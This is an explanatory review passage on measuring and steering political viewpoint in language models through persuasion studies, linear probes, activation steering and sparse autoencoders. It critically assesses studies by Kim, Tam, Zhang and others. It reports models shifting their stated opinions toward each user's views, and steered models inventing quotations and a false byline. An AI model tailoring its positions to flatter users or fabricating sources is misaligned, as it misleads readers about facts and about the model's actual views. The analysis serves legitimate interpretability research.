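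In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an older experiment on the 2024 American presidential election, three models expressed pro-Biden views to participants of every initial leaning. The paper reports a correlation between how far the replies leaned towards Biden and the shift among neutral voters. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because a voter who was already warming to Biden might have asked questions that drew more favourable replies.

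### Whether opinions become more alike

A shift in the average is different from homogenisation. If a conversation moves everybody one point towards a carbon tax, the average rises by one and people disagree as much as before. If it instead moves each person a fraction *a* of the way towards the model's position *m*, an opinion *x* becomes

*x* + *a*(*m* − *x*),

and the standard deviation, a measure of how far opinions spread around their average, shrinks to (1 − *a*) times its old value. With *a* = 0.1, a standard deviation of 3 points falls to 2.7. When *m* equals the average opinion, the average doesn't move at all, so an experiment that measures only averages would miss the narrowing completely.

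Among these experiments, *DeliberationBench* is the one that measures the spread, and it found no narrowing:

| Change on a 0–10 scale | After talking to a model | In the deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, American policy questions | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Standard deviation, questions about chatbots | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | +0.03 | −0.31 |

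The increase in spread was not significantly larger than among people who had talked about travel (*p* = 0.07), and the party gap barely changed. The conversations therefore probably didn't polarise people, but they also didn't bring them together as the group discussions did. In this experiment, the six models had similar effects on opinion, whichever company made them, and no difference between them remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

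The formula assumes that a model takes the same position with everyone, but the experiments with identity cues give good reason to doubt this. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), ordinary conversation barely changed people's opinions, while the models shifted clearly towards the views of the people they were talking to. The gap between the two shrank from about 3.5 to 1.7 points, mostly because of the models' shift. A model that adapts to each user has no fixed position to pull everyone towards, so differences between users can survive.

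*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that chatbots arguing from a political stance persuade moderates more readily, while people with extreme views may become more entrenched. This evidence is exploratory and comes from reading the conversations.

Pooling the results of the large persuasion experiments can't show whether everyday use of language models makes people's opinions converge. In the second study by Chen, Kalla and Le, every model argued against the participant's existing view. Successful persuasion would bring supporters and opponents closer together, but only because the researchers had sent the two groups opposite messages. Everyday users aren't assigned messages based on their views.

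Opinion scales also don't measure whether the range of arguments people know has narrowed. Two people who read the same answer about a carbon tax might still rate the tax 2 and 8 out of 10, even if both now rely on the same few arguments.

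## Finding partisan viewpoint in a model's activations

Questionnaires, writing tests and reader ratings all measure a model's political lean from its text. Text alone can't show whether the lean comes from something stable inside the model or from the wording of each prompt. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for a pattern that tracks partisan viewpoint across many different texts. They have found such patterns in several small models, but this doesn't necessarily mean the models hold those viewpoints.

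### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers called activations. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

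Part of each adjustment comes from attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The senator opposed the carbon tax because it", attention heads can bring information about the senator and the tax to the word "it". The last token's activations can therefore reflect the whole passage, so researchers often record activations at that token.

A single number in a model's activations rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept, but a weighted sum of all the numbers sometimes does. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) make the idea that concepts correspond to directions testable. If concepts do correspond to directions, a weighted sum should predict the concept accurately, and a more flexible formula should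 do no better.

### How to train and score a linear probe

To build a partisan probe, a researcher collects texts by authors whose party is known, runs each text through the model and saves the activations from one layer. The researcher then holds back some of the texts and fits the weights on the rest. With two labels, the usual method is logistic regression:

*P*(Republican) = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

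Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The product *w*·*h* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the known parties as well as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on the texts held back. In cross-validation, the researcher repeats the training and testing with different parts of the data held back and averages the results.

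Rescaling *w* to length one gives a pure direction, ω̂. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, defines a text's partisan score as its projection onto that direction:

*s* = *h*·ω̂.

Positive scores lie towards the Republican end and negative scores towards the Democratic end. Suppose a model had only three activations and the direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8). A text with activations (2, −1, 0.5) would score 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6, and one with activations (−1, 3, −0.5) would score −0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = −1.0. The middle activation differs most between the two texts but doesn't affect the score because its weight is zero.

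### Voting records in three open models

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, three open models with about seven billion parameters each. They asked each model to generate a statement by each of the 552 politicians on their list for the 2019–2021 Congress, which included the president. They recorded the activations before the model had written any of the statement. They then used probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score from these activations. The score runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and is calculated from voting records, using a method related to the one Aldahoul and colleagues used to place models among members of Congress.

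Each model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads apiece, and Kim and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 1,024 heads. Because the scores are continuous, they used ridge regression, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ(*y* − θ·*x*)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where *y* is a politician's score and *x* is the head's activations. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit quirks of the training data. Kim and colleagues trained on half of the politicians, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

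They measured success with the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true rankings of politicians. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Many heads in roughly layers 10 to 20 scored around 0.8, although Vicuna's best head was in layer 24. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlations slightly, to between 0.864 and 0.885.

Picking the best of 1,024 probes will produce some correlation by luck. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so luck explains little of the result. Flexible non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, scoring 0.855 for Llama 2, 0.838 for Mistral and 0.872 for Vicuna. By Kim and colleagues' test, the models therefore represent this measure of ideology as a direction.

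Much of the correlation could still come from party membership alone. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and don't overlap on the ideology scale. A probe that identified everyone's party but ranked the members of each party at random would get a correlation of 0.75. If its rankings within the parties instead had an average correlation of *r* with the true ones, the overall correlation would be (3 + *r*)/4, so an overall correlation of 0.854 implies an *r* of about 0.42. This rough calculation suggests that the probe distinguishes Democrats from Republicans much better than it distinguishes moderate Democrats from left-wing ones.

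### Names, news outlets and essays

The probes might also be detecting information the model has stored about each politician. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a Brown University thesis, Nourji (2026) tested this by asking models to spell politicians' names backwards, a task with no political content. Probes on the best heads still reached correlations of 0.77 in Llama 2, 0.68 in Llama 3.1 and 0.69 in Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.85, 0.88 and 0.83 under Kim's original prompt. A name alone is therefore enough to account for most of the correlation, and the results from the spelling task are close to what party membership alone would produce.

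Kim and colleagues have better evidence that their direction generalises. They applied the probes, without retraining, to prompts that asked for statements from 400 American news outlets. The predictions correlated with Ad Fontes Media's ratings of the outlets' political slant at 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. Ad Fontes has panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning members score individual articles. A probe that had only memorised facts about lawmakers couldn't have made these predictions. But each prompt named the outlet, so the models could again draw on a known reputation.

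The probes were also run on essays that named no politician or outlet. In a Mistral essay on abortion, the probe on one attention head gave liberal readings where the text described a woman's right to decide about her own body, and conservative readings where it described abortion as the ending of a human life. Its readings followed the argument in each passage, even though the same model had written the whole essay.

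Such token-by-token readings could help detect answers that present a contested position as settled, because they show whether both sides' arguments appear, which an average over the whole essay would hide. But Kim and colleagues offer the essays as examples and don't measure how often the readings match human judgments of each passage.

### A partisan direction in congressional tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used politicians' tweets instead of their names, with a dataset of 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam ran each tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version with alignment training, and trained a logistic regression probe on each layer to predict the author's party.

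Tam scored the probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two Republican tweets score 0.20 and 0.05 and two Democratic tweets score 0.10 and −0.10, the Republican tweet scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

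| Layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Cross-validated AUC |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 onwards | 0.92–0.945 |

The early layers may contain political information despite their low figures. Tam kept only the last token's activations, and a tweet's last token may be a full stop or part of a link. Attention heads need several layers to move information from the rest of the tweet to that position, so some of the rise in AUC may reflect this movement.

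Tam concentrated on layer 18, where the cross-validated AUC was 0.935. *The Neutral Mask* gives the average partisan scores there as −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican ones, with standard deviations of 0.073 and 0.097. Cohen's *d* expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread within the groups:

*d* = (0.080 − (−0.086)) / √((0.073² + 0.097²)/2) = 0.166/0.0858 ≈ 1.93.

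Tam reports 1.94, and the small difference probably comes from rounding. The averages are nearly two standard deviations apart, but the groups still overlap.

When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. That can't be compared directly with an AUC of 0.935, because AUC is not a percentage of correct answers. If the scores followed bell curves and the parties had equal numbers of tweets, the figures for layer 18 would correspond to about 83–86% correct. Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show. The gap of about 20 percentage points fits that conclusion, but the probe had also been trained on well over 100,000 labelled tweets, while the model answered without such training.

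Tam doesn't report a comparison between the probe and a simple classifier trained only on word counts from the same tweets. If the classifier did nearly as well, the probe's result would mostly show that Republicans and Democrats use different words.

### What else could separate the tweets

Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each politician's tweets in the same fold. Even a thousand politicians would average about 190 tweets each, so a random split would put nearly every politician's tweets in both the training and test data. The probe could then learn to recognise individual politicians by their home state, favourite hashtags or habitual phrases, and infer their party from that.

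One of Tam's examples shows how this could happen. The Republican senator Rand Paul posts "Happy Festivus" every December, and Tam cites the greeting as a tweet with no partisan signal. A probe trained on one year's greeting, labelled Republican, could classify the next year's correctly without detecting anything partisan in it. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on politicians who were not in the training data.

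The dates and topics of the tweets could also help the probe predict party. The tweets span all of Donald Trump's first presidency and about two years of Joe Biden's, and attacks on a sitting president mostly come from the other party. A probe may therefore learn who was criticising the government at the time, which is related to ideology, but the relationship would reverse when the other party took the presidency. If members of one party tweeted more in certain months, references to events in those months would also help the probe identify party.

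Two further tests would separate these explanations. One would hold out every tweet by some members, and the other would train on tweets from before 2021 and test on later ones. A large drop in AUC on either test would mean the current figure overstates how well the direction tracks partisan viewpoint.

### Whether one axis is enough

Any probe of this kind produces one number per text, even if politics varies in several ways. Tam suspects that the model uses more than one dimension to represent politics, because a simpler direction worked much less well. That direction, the average activation of Republican tweets minus the average for Democratic tweets, reached an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18.

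This gap doesn't show that there are several dimensions. Suppose a model had two activations. The first equals a tweet's lean (+1 or −1) plus a number that depends only on its topic, and the second equals the topic number alone. If each topic is equally common in both parties' tweets, the parties' averages differ only in the first activation, so the simple method uses only that one. If the topic number has a standard deviation of 2.5, that method's AUC would be about 0.71. A trained probe could subtract the second activation from the first and separate the tweets perfectly. Both methods use a single direction, but the trained probe's direction cancels the effect of topic.

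Results from another dataset support this explanation. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about each of 970 news headlines. Because the paired statements were about the same event, the two sides differed much less in topic than they do in tweets. In Llama 3 8B, the difference between averages classified 92% of test statements correctly, close to the trained probe's 96%.

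Hu and colleagues also offer more direct evidence of several axes. They divided politics into four dimensions and learned separate directions for each:

| Dimension | Left-leaning end | Right-leaning end | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, jobs, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
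| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ issues |

If a model placed all of politics on one axis, its directions for economic equality and civil authority should be opposite, with a similarity near −1. In layer 28 of Llama 3 8B, the similarity was −0.17, so the two directions were nearly unrelated. In layer 8 it was +0.85, which Hu and colleagues interpret as the model confusing left and right. But left-leaning and right-leaning statements still overlapped heavily in the early layers, and the method used to find these directions picks out the largest variation in the data, which at that stage may have little to do with politics.

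The study covered eight open models with between one and eight billion parameters. The trained probes averaged 92–96% accuracy across the four dimensions, using the best layer for each. On questions from outside sources, a probe trained on a single left–right axis lost accuracy, while the separate probes remained accurate. One of those sources was the 8values questionnaire, which also supplied the definitions of the four dimensions, so the test favoured the separate probes. GPT-4o wrote all the statements from those definitions, and real politicians rarely express one dimension so cleanly.

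The free-market objection to a carbon tax and the worry about other countries could both count as Republican on a single partisan score. Using separate economic and diplomatic directions might distinguish them.

### Beyond the United States

Nourji also applied Kim's method to 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004, using left–right scores calculated from their votes.

| Correlation for the best head | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
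|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congresses between 1999 and 2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The results for American politicians of the same period were high, so the age of the European data can't explain the gap. The models may know less about individual European politicians, who appear less often in English text. The European left–right divide may also differ from the American one, and Nourji can't separate these explanations.

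Heads that predicted American ideology well also tended to predict European ideology well. Across all heads, the two sets of results had rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 when one set came from a name-reversal task. This overlap shows that the information is in similar places, but it doesn't show that a single left–right axis covers both parliaments, because Nourji trained separate probes for each and one head can contain many directions.

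Kim and colleagues applied their American direction to 411 parties outside the United States. Its correlation with the parties' left–right scores was 0.531 overall, above 0.84 for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and weak or negative for some other countries. So a score from such a probe needs a stated reference population, just as a questionnaire score does.

### When the model speaks as a liberal or a conservative

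Using a probe also assumes that a direction has the same meaning across prompts. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested this assumption in eight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their prompts told a model to respond as an American liberal Democrat, an American conservative Republican or a helpful assistant, or gave it no role.

The study recorded activations for 9,493 common words and built axes from pairs of opposites, including one from liberal to conservative and one from good to bad. When Llama 3.1 8B had no role, a word's positions on these two axes were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal role, words nearer "liberal" were nearer "good" (0.75), and under the conservative role, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (0.79). The other axes shifted in similar ways across all eight models.

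The change also affected the output of probes for truth. Kozlowski and colleagues trained these probes on uncontroversial statements with no role in the prompt, then applied them to disputed claims that liberals usually accept. For one linear probe, the median probability that such a claim was true was 86% with no role, 98% under the liberal role, and well below 50% under the conservative role. The probe hadn't changed, so the same claims must have produced different activations.

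These results complicate the search for one partisan viewpoint inside a model, because the same model can represent a contested claim as true or false depending on whose voice it has been told to adopt. They are also consistent with the identity-cue experiments, in which a sentence about the asker changed a model's answers. However, Kozlowski and colleagues tested only the effect of telling a model whom to imitate, not of telling it who is asking.

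### Recognising a party and holding a view

A reader can tell that a leaflet comes from the Republican Party without agreeing with it. A probe trained to predict authors' parties measures this kind of recognition. A model with no political lean in its own answers would still need this recognition to continue a politician's speech in the right style or to summarise a debate without confusing the speakers.

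A probe can score a model's activations as partisan even when the model's output is neutral. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the openings of 84 neutral sentences, including one about cooking a steak, and measured the partisan score of each. Almost every score was positive, on the Republican side of the scale, and the average was 0.169, compared with 0.080 for Republican tweets. Yet Tam found the model's continuations neutral. The most likely reason for the high scores is that the probe was trained on complete tweets, and unfinished sentences produce different activations for reasons unrelated to politics. A positive score is therefore enough to call a text Republican only if the text resembles those used for training.

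A probe can also score text as leaning one way when readers would see it leaning the other. When Kim and colleagues asked their three models for essays on divisive topics, the average scores were slightly conservative, from 0.048 to 0.143 on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o rated other statements from the same models as left of centre. The prompts differed, but this is a reason not to use a probe's average score to measure a model's political lean.

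Truth probes come closer to measuring a view, because they test whether a model represents a claim as correct rather than whose claim it is. When the prompt assigned no role, the truth probes in *Persona Perspectives* classified most liberal claims as true, and the model's answers also tended to endorse liberal positions. But some of the claims were about climate change and election fraud, where the evidence favours one side, so the result doesn't measure political lean alone. Testing only claims about contested questions would be more informative.

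High accuracy also doesn't show that a model uses the direction when it writes, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the next word. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the text changes. Tam and Kim et al. both report that it does.

Almost all of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and even the largest model in *Persona Perspectives* had weights that anyone could download. Outside researchers can't read the activations of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies that run those models could train the same probes, ideally testing them on authors, dates and countries that weren't in the training data.

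## Steering a model's politics and what alignment training leaves in place

A probe can't show whether a model uses its partisan direction when it writes. To test this, researchers use steering, which changes the activations while the model writes but keeps the prompt and weights the same. If the text then changes consistently, the new activations must be the cause. Researchers have used steering to make several small open models write text that is more left-wing or right-wing. Tam also used it to study how alignment training affects a model's partisan direction. Tam concluded that training disconnects the direction from the text without deleting it, but the experiments support only part of that conclusion.

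### Adding a direction and taking it away

Steering usually means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *α*ω̂.

As before, *h* is the list of activations and ω̂ the direction, while *α* sets the size of the push. If the direction runs from Democratic to Republican, a positive *α* pushes the model to the right and a negative one to the left. Ablation removes the direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it:

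*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·ω̂)ω̂.

In the earlier example with three activations, the direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a text with activations (2, −1, 0.5) had a partisan score of 1.6. A push with *α* = 3 changes the activations to (3.8, −1, 2.9) and the score to 4.6. Ablation changes them to (1.04, −1, −0.78) and the score to 0.

Adding a direction to a model's activations shows that the direction can change the text, but adding a large amount may produce activations that never occur in normal use. Ablation is better evidence about ordinary behaviour because it removes only what the model had computed. If a text is still slanted after ablation, the slant came at least partly from somewhere else or later layers rebuilt it.

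### Essays, labels and votes

Kim and colleagues adjusted the attention heads that best predicted politicians' ideology, between 16 and 96 at a time. They asked three models for statements on nine issues, including immigration and gun control, and collected 1,134 texts. GPT-4o rated the slant of each text on a seven-point scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum.

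Stronger steering to the right produced more conservative texts in all three models. The correlation between steering strength and the slant of the text reached 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and less well on free speech and trust in science. It also worked on a 2023 strike by American car workers, which happened after Llama 2's training data cutoff. Steering strengths beyond 30 on the scale used produced incoherent text.

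Steering the middle to last layers had almost no effect, although the attention head that best predicted ideology in Vicuna was in layer 24 of 32. This suggests that a probe can detect ideology in parts of a model that have little influence on what it writes.

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied the same method to tasks other than essay writing. In one, the models labelled 240 policy statements, written by GPT-4o mini in the names of members of Congress, as liberal or conservative. When Zhang pushed Llama 2 to the left, it labelled more of the statements conservative, as if it were judging them from its new position. Llama 3.1, pushed the same way, mostly labelled more of them liberal. Most of the correlations between push and label exceed 0.8 in absolute value, but each is based on only seven averages, so they are weak evidence of how large the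 effect was.

Zhang also told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Under the liberal role, the models overwhelmingly chose Biden however they were steered. Under the conservative role, steering to the right made Llama 3.1 choose Trump more often but made Llama 2 choose Biden more often. Qwen 2.5's choices barely changed.

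The last task was to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. When steered left, Llama 2 rewrote a statement about transgender students to include "systemic oppression and discrimination". Steering to the right made the rewrites more conservative and sometimes incoherent. The prompt started each reply with "Here's a neutral version of the text", so a reader would have seen the slanted versions labelled as neutral.

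A direction that shifts essays toward one political side can therefore have the opposite effect, or none, on another task. Zhang (2026), in a thesis also titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used a direction learned from text to steer an image generator, which changed the people and the visual style in its pictures.

### Directions learned from English

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the Political Compass Test. They measured the difference between each attention head's average activations on liberal and conservative texts, then shifted the activations of 256 of the model's 1,024 heads along that difference. In English, the answers moved towards the chosen side under all 11 wordings of the instructions, and nearly all remained usable.

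The same English directions also moved answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that these languages share some of the model's representation of left and right. But steering also made many answers unusable. At the strength used in the main experiment, a leftward push raised the average number of Turkish propositions without a usable answer from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, so the model's new position in Turkish depends on fewer than half the items. A rightward push in Romanian raised the number of unusable answers from 2.9 to 25.6, while Slovenian was almost unaffected at that strength.

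*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) adds a step that maps the directions for different languages into a shared space, which reduces differences in stance between the languages. Hu and colleagues, who worked with eight open models, also steered responses towards chosen political leanings.

### Reversed stances and invented quotations

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along the partisan direction learned from congressional tweets. The pushes were at layer 18, which leaves later layers to act on the change, and measured 15–30% of the length of the activation list. The model had to complete 150 sentence openings, most of them about issues that divide the parties. Tam gives these examples:

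| Opening | Pushed left | Direction removed | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would… | Calls it fairer and more effective | Calls it a step back for patient care | Calls it a nightmare for taxpayers |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would… | Cites the Economic Policy Institute on gains for 41 million workers | Gives benefits and costs | Cites the Cato Institute on a cost of $1,200 per family |
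| Repealing Obamacare would… | Quotes a Democrat who calls repeal "reckless" | Predicts a public health crisis | Warns of higher costs and lists medical charities opposed to repeal |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be… | Quotes Barack Obama calling it a "grave threat" | Calls it a disaster for democracy | Calls it a power grab by Trump, then defends its legality |
| Bernie Sanders represents… | The progressive wing, as a champion of the working class | Vermont in the Senate | The radical left |

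On Medicare for All, the direction of steering determined which side's case the model presented as settled. In the Sanders example, steering mainly changed whether the model described him in the vocabulary and tone of one party or the other.

Pushing the model left or right also changed its responses to some prompts with no obvious political content. Asked where in the United States to move, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a leftward push, and cities including Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa after a rightward one. Advice on buying a car or heating a home didn't change in any political way.

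Many of the steered texts included invented quotations. Even with the weakest steering Tam tried, the rightward answer on Medicare for All quoted Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, predicting a "massive tax increase" of 20–30%. Other texts attributed quotations to Anthony Fauci, who led the American infectious diseases institute, and Marc Siegel, a physician and commentator. Tam could not trace the quotations to anything these people had said. They would be particularly misleading because they make a partisan claim look like reporting.

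The examples are better evidence that the partisan direction influences whom the model quotes than that steering causes it to invent sources. With the direction removed, the model also produced a false byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley, complete with a date and time. Tam doesn't show what the model wrote without any intervention, so there is no baseline for how often it invents sources.

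### Pushes and ablations that went wrong

After a rightward push, the model still argued against repealing Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law that Republicans spent years trying to repeal. Tam counts this as a change of register because the text opposed repeal after both pushes, but the rightward push also failed to change the stance. The Supreme Court example looks reversed, since recent proposals to add seats to the court came from Democrats, yet the leftward push produced an attack on the idea and the rightward push partly defended it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam acknowledges that pushes sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect.

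Ablation was also unreliable. It produced a plain biography of Sanders, but the Medicare answer sounded conservative and the Obamacare answer liberal. Tam suggests that the model may have a general left lean spread across its weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore the signal. A left lean alone wouldn't explain the conservative Medicare answer.

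Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 completions changed as intended, or what happens after an equally large push in a random direction. Opposite pushes often produced opposite arguments, which a random disturbance would be unlikely to do. But examples alone can't show how reliable the method is.

Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found much weaker effects in the same Llama model. They used questions with two possible answers, one of them liberal, and chose their own steering direction and layer. Across the layers they tried, steering moved the probability of a liberal answer only between 96% and 80%. As they steered harder to the right, Llama refused to answer more often instead of giving conservative answers. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model of similar size, the probability moved between nearly 100% and 45%, and refusals were rare.

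### Breaking a direction into features

A partisan direction combines whatever separates Republican from Democratic texts, which could include policies, insults and punctuation. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such ingredients. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Each feature has a direction *d*ᵢ and an activation *z*ᵢ, which is zero for most features on any given text. The constant *b* is the same for every text.

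Tam trained autoencoders on the activations from the congressional tweets. The dictionary for layer 18 has 32,768 features, and the autoencoder keeps 64 of them for each text. An earlier design without this limit used more than 27,000 features at once, too many to interpret. Party remained easy to predict from the 64 features, with an AUC of 0.911 compared with 0.935 for the original activations.

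The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so Tam took those with the most weight in predicting party, read the 30 tweets that activated each one most, and chose five features with recognisable political content. Tam labelled one feature anti-Biden rhetoric, since all 30 of its top tweets came from Republicans, and another, whose top 30 all came from Democrats, progressive advocacy.

These labels are interpretations. *The Amplifying Mirror* describes the progressive feature as being about voting rights and democracy, while *The Neutral Mask* describes it as legislative advocacy. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that a label based on the texts that most activate a feature may describe when the feature is active, not what it causes.

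### The same model before and after alignment training

For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam ran the 84 sentence openings described earlier through both the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The openings covered political disputes, historical events, science and everyday subjects. Tam projected the layer 18 activations of both versions onto the partisan direction learned from the aligned version.

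| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest score | −0.500 to 1.253 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active across all openings | 706 | 244 |
| The five policy features | Occasionally active | Zero on every opening |

The base model took sides, but not always the same side. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". When prompted with an opening about the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, it wrote as the organisation, using "we". The aligned model described the organisation in the third person and called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" before setting out the arguments.

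Tam judged the aligned model's completions of all 84 short openings to be neutral and attributes the left lean in other studies to forced-choice questions. But versions of Llama 3.1 wrote one-sided texts for IssueBench, which doesn't force a choice, so a model that completes short openings neutrally may still write one-sided essays.

The change in range depends only on the openings with the most extreme scores. The base model's highest score came from an opening about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The standard deviation is a better measure because it uses all 84 scores, and it also fell by a factor of more than three. The scores became more tightly clustered, but their average moved further from zero, even though Tam describes them as moving towards the centre.

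A more basic problem is that the probe learned its direction from the aligned model. Tam concedes in a footnote that the base model's scores therefore shouldn't be read as Republican or Democratic. The base model's wide range of scores may not have measured partisanship at all, so the aligned model's narrower range can't show that a partisan signal shrank.

Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that base and aligned models had very similar directions for truthfulness but different ones for refusal. Partisanship could follow either pattern, and training a second probe on the base model would help show which.

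The format of the prompts may also have affected the comparison. The aligned model's answers look like chatbot replies, which suggests that Tam presented the openings as chat messages, although the paper doesn't specify this. Chat messages normally end with the same formatting markers whatever their subject. If Tam measured the activations at those markers, the 84 openings would look more alike and share more features for that reason alone.

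The autoencoder sets every feature outside the 64 strongest to zero, so it can't distinguish a weak feature from an absent one. The finding Tam stresses, that the policy features were exactly zero in the aligned model and not just weaker, is therefore less strong evidence than it sounds. In the base model, the anti-Biden feature was active on the Heritage Foundation opening. A feature that Tam associated with social justice was active on only six openings, three of which were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

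### Where the average score of 0.169 comes from

To explain why neutral text scores on the Republican side, Tam used the autoencoder's formula to split the score into three parts:

*h*·ω̂ = *b*·ω̂ + Σ *z*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ·ω̂) + *ε*·ω̂.

The last term is the error, meaning whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

| Part | Contribution to the average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
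| Error | 0.013 | 8% |
| Total | 0.169 | 100% |

The parts add up to 0.168 because of rounding. Tam interprets the constant as the position of the average congressional tweet and concludes that most of the score reflects the autoencoder's training data rather than the model's politics.

Tam's own figures contradict the first half of that interpretation. The average Democratic tweet scores −0.086 and the average Republican tweet 0.080, so the average of all tweets lies between them. The constant is higher than both. Relative to the constant, the features and the error therefore lower the average tweet's score by at least 0.034, but they raise the score for the 84 openings by 0.054. The constant is the same for tweets and openings, so it can't explain why the openings score higher.

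Style could still be the explanation. On an average opening, about 34 features contribute 0.232 towards the Republican end and about 30 contribute 0.191 towards the Democratic end, which leaves a net 0.041 towards the Republican end. The largest contributor on 83 of the 84 openings was a feature that responds to numbered points, cited sources and formal language. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam lists for this feature, so formal writing moves the score to the right whatever its argument.

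This feature adds about 0.03, which Tam reports as 79.4% of the features' net contribution. The percentage is so high because the other contributions almost cancel out. Of the total contributions towards the Republican end, 0.03 is only about a seventh. This result is good evidence that style affects the score, but it doesn't establish that style explains the whole offset.

### Pushing one feature at a time

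Tam then steered both versions of the model along each of six directions: two policy features, three features that Tam associated with style, and the whole partisan direction. Tam used 12 openings and five values of *α* for each direction, which produced 360 texts per version.

| Direction pushed, with *α* = 6 | Change in partisan score |
|---|---|
| Whole partisan direction | 12.00 |
| Anti-Biden rhetoric | 1.46 |
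| Progressive advocacy | −1.28 |
| Formal discourse | 0.44 |
| Energy, taxes and spending | 1.29 |
| Institutional voice | −1.16 |

When steered along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the aligned model described what the programmes are designed to do. Tam reports the same pattern across the openings and concludes that alignment training cut the causal link between partisan activations and the text a model produces.

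Only one of Tam's printed examples shows the base model reversing its position. When steered towards progressive views, the model defended diversity programmes and called abortion "a right, not a privilege", but it had already supported the programmes and used those exact words about abortion without steering. A count of how many texts changed sides in each version of the model would be more convincing.

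Tam also notes that each push moved the partisan score by the same amount in both versions. This was guaranteed, because the score is a weighted sum of the activations and Tam added the same numbers to the activations of both versions.

### Why the whole direction can work when single features don't

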